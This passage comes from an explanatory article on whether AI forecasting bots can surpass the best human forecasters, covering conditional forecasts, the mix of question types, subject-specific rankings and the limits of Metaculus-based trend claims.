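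Breaking the forecast into steps would provide earlier evidence. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends conditional questions for very long-range subjects where direct forecasts don't work well. For instance, a 1% forecast could be the product of a 20% chance of formal talks, a 25% chance of workable verification if talks happen, and a 20% chance of a signed treaty if both happen. If talks began next year, the forecast should rise to 5%, and the 20% for talks could be scored alongside other short-range forecasts.

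Even if the 1% forecast were accurate, it wouldn't be enough for donors to decide whether to fund the campaign. They need to know how much their money would change the chance, which is a causal question.

### What surpassing the best humans would mean

If bots lead on some types of question and trail on others, the overall winner depends on the mix of questions. For example, if bots beat the best humans by 6 points on ordinary short-range questions but lose by 12 on conditional ones, they will come out ahead only on benchmarks where fewer than a third of the questions are conditional. The ranking may also vary by subject. In July 2026, Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else.

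The best human forecasters may also vary with the question. AI experts may be better than superforecasters at predicting the future of AI, and economists who have studied similar policies may be best at predicting a policy's effect.

Clients often need help deciding what to ask, but tournaments don't measure this skill because they give the bots finished questions. Good Judgment says that in its trials, AI wrote ambiguous resolution criteria and assumed there was data where none existed. The company is not neutral, since it sells help with writing questions.

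The gain of 0.9 points a month was measured on Metaculus questions, so it can support a prediction that bots will pass the best humans on similar questions. A claim that bots are better forecasters in general would require them to beat the strongest available people on long-range, conditional and causal questions too. Nobody will be able to show that the bots of late 2026 do this on five-year questions until the end of 2031.
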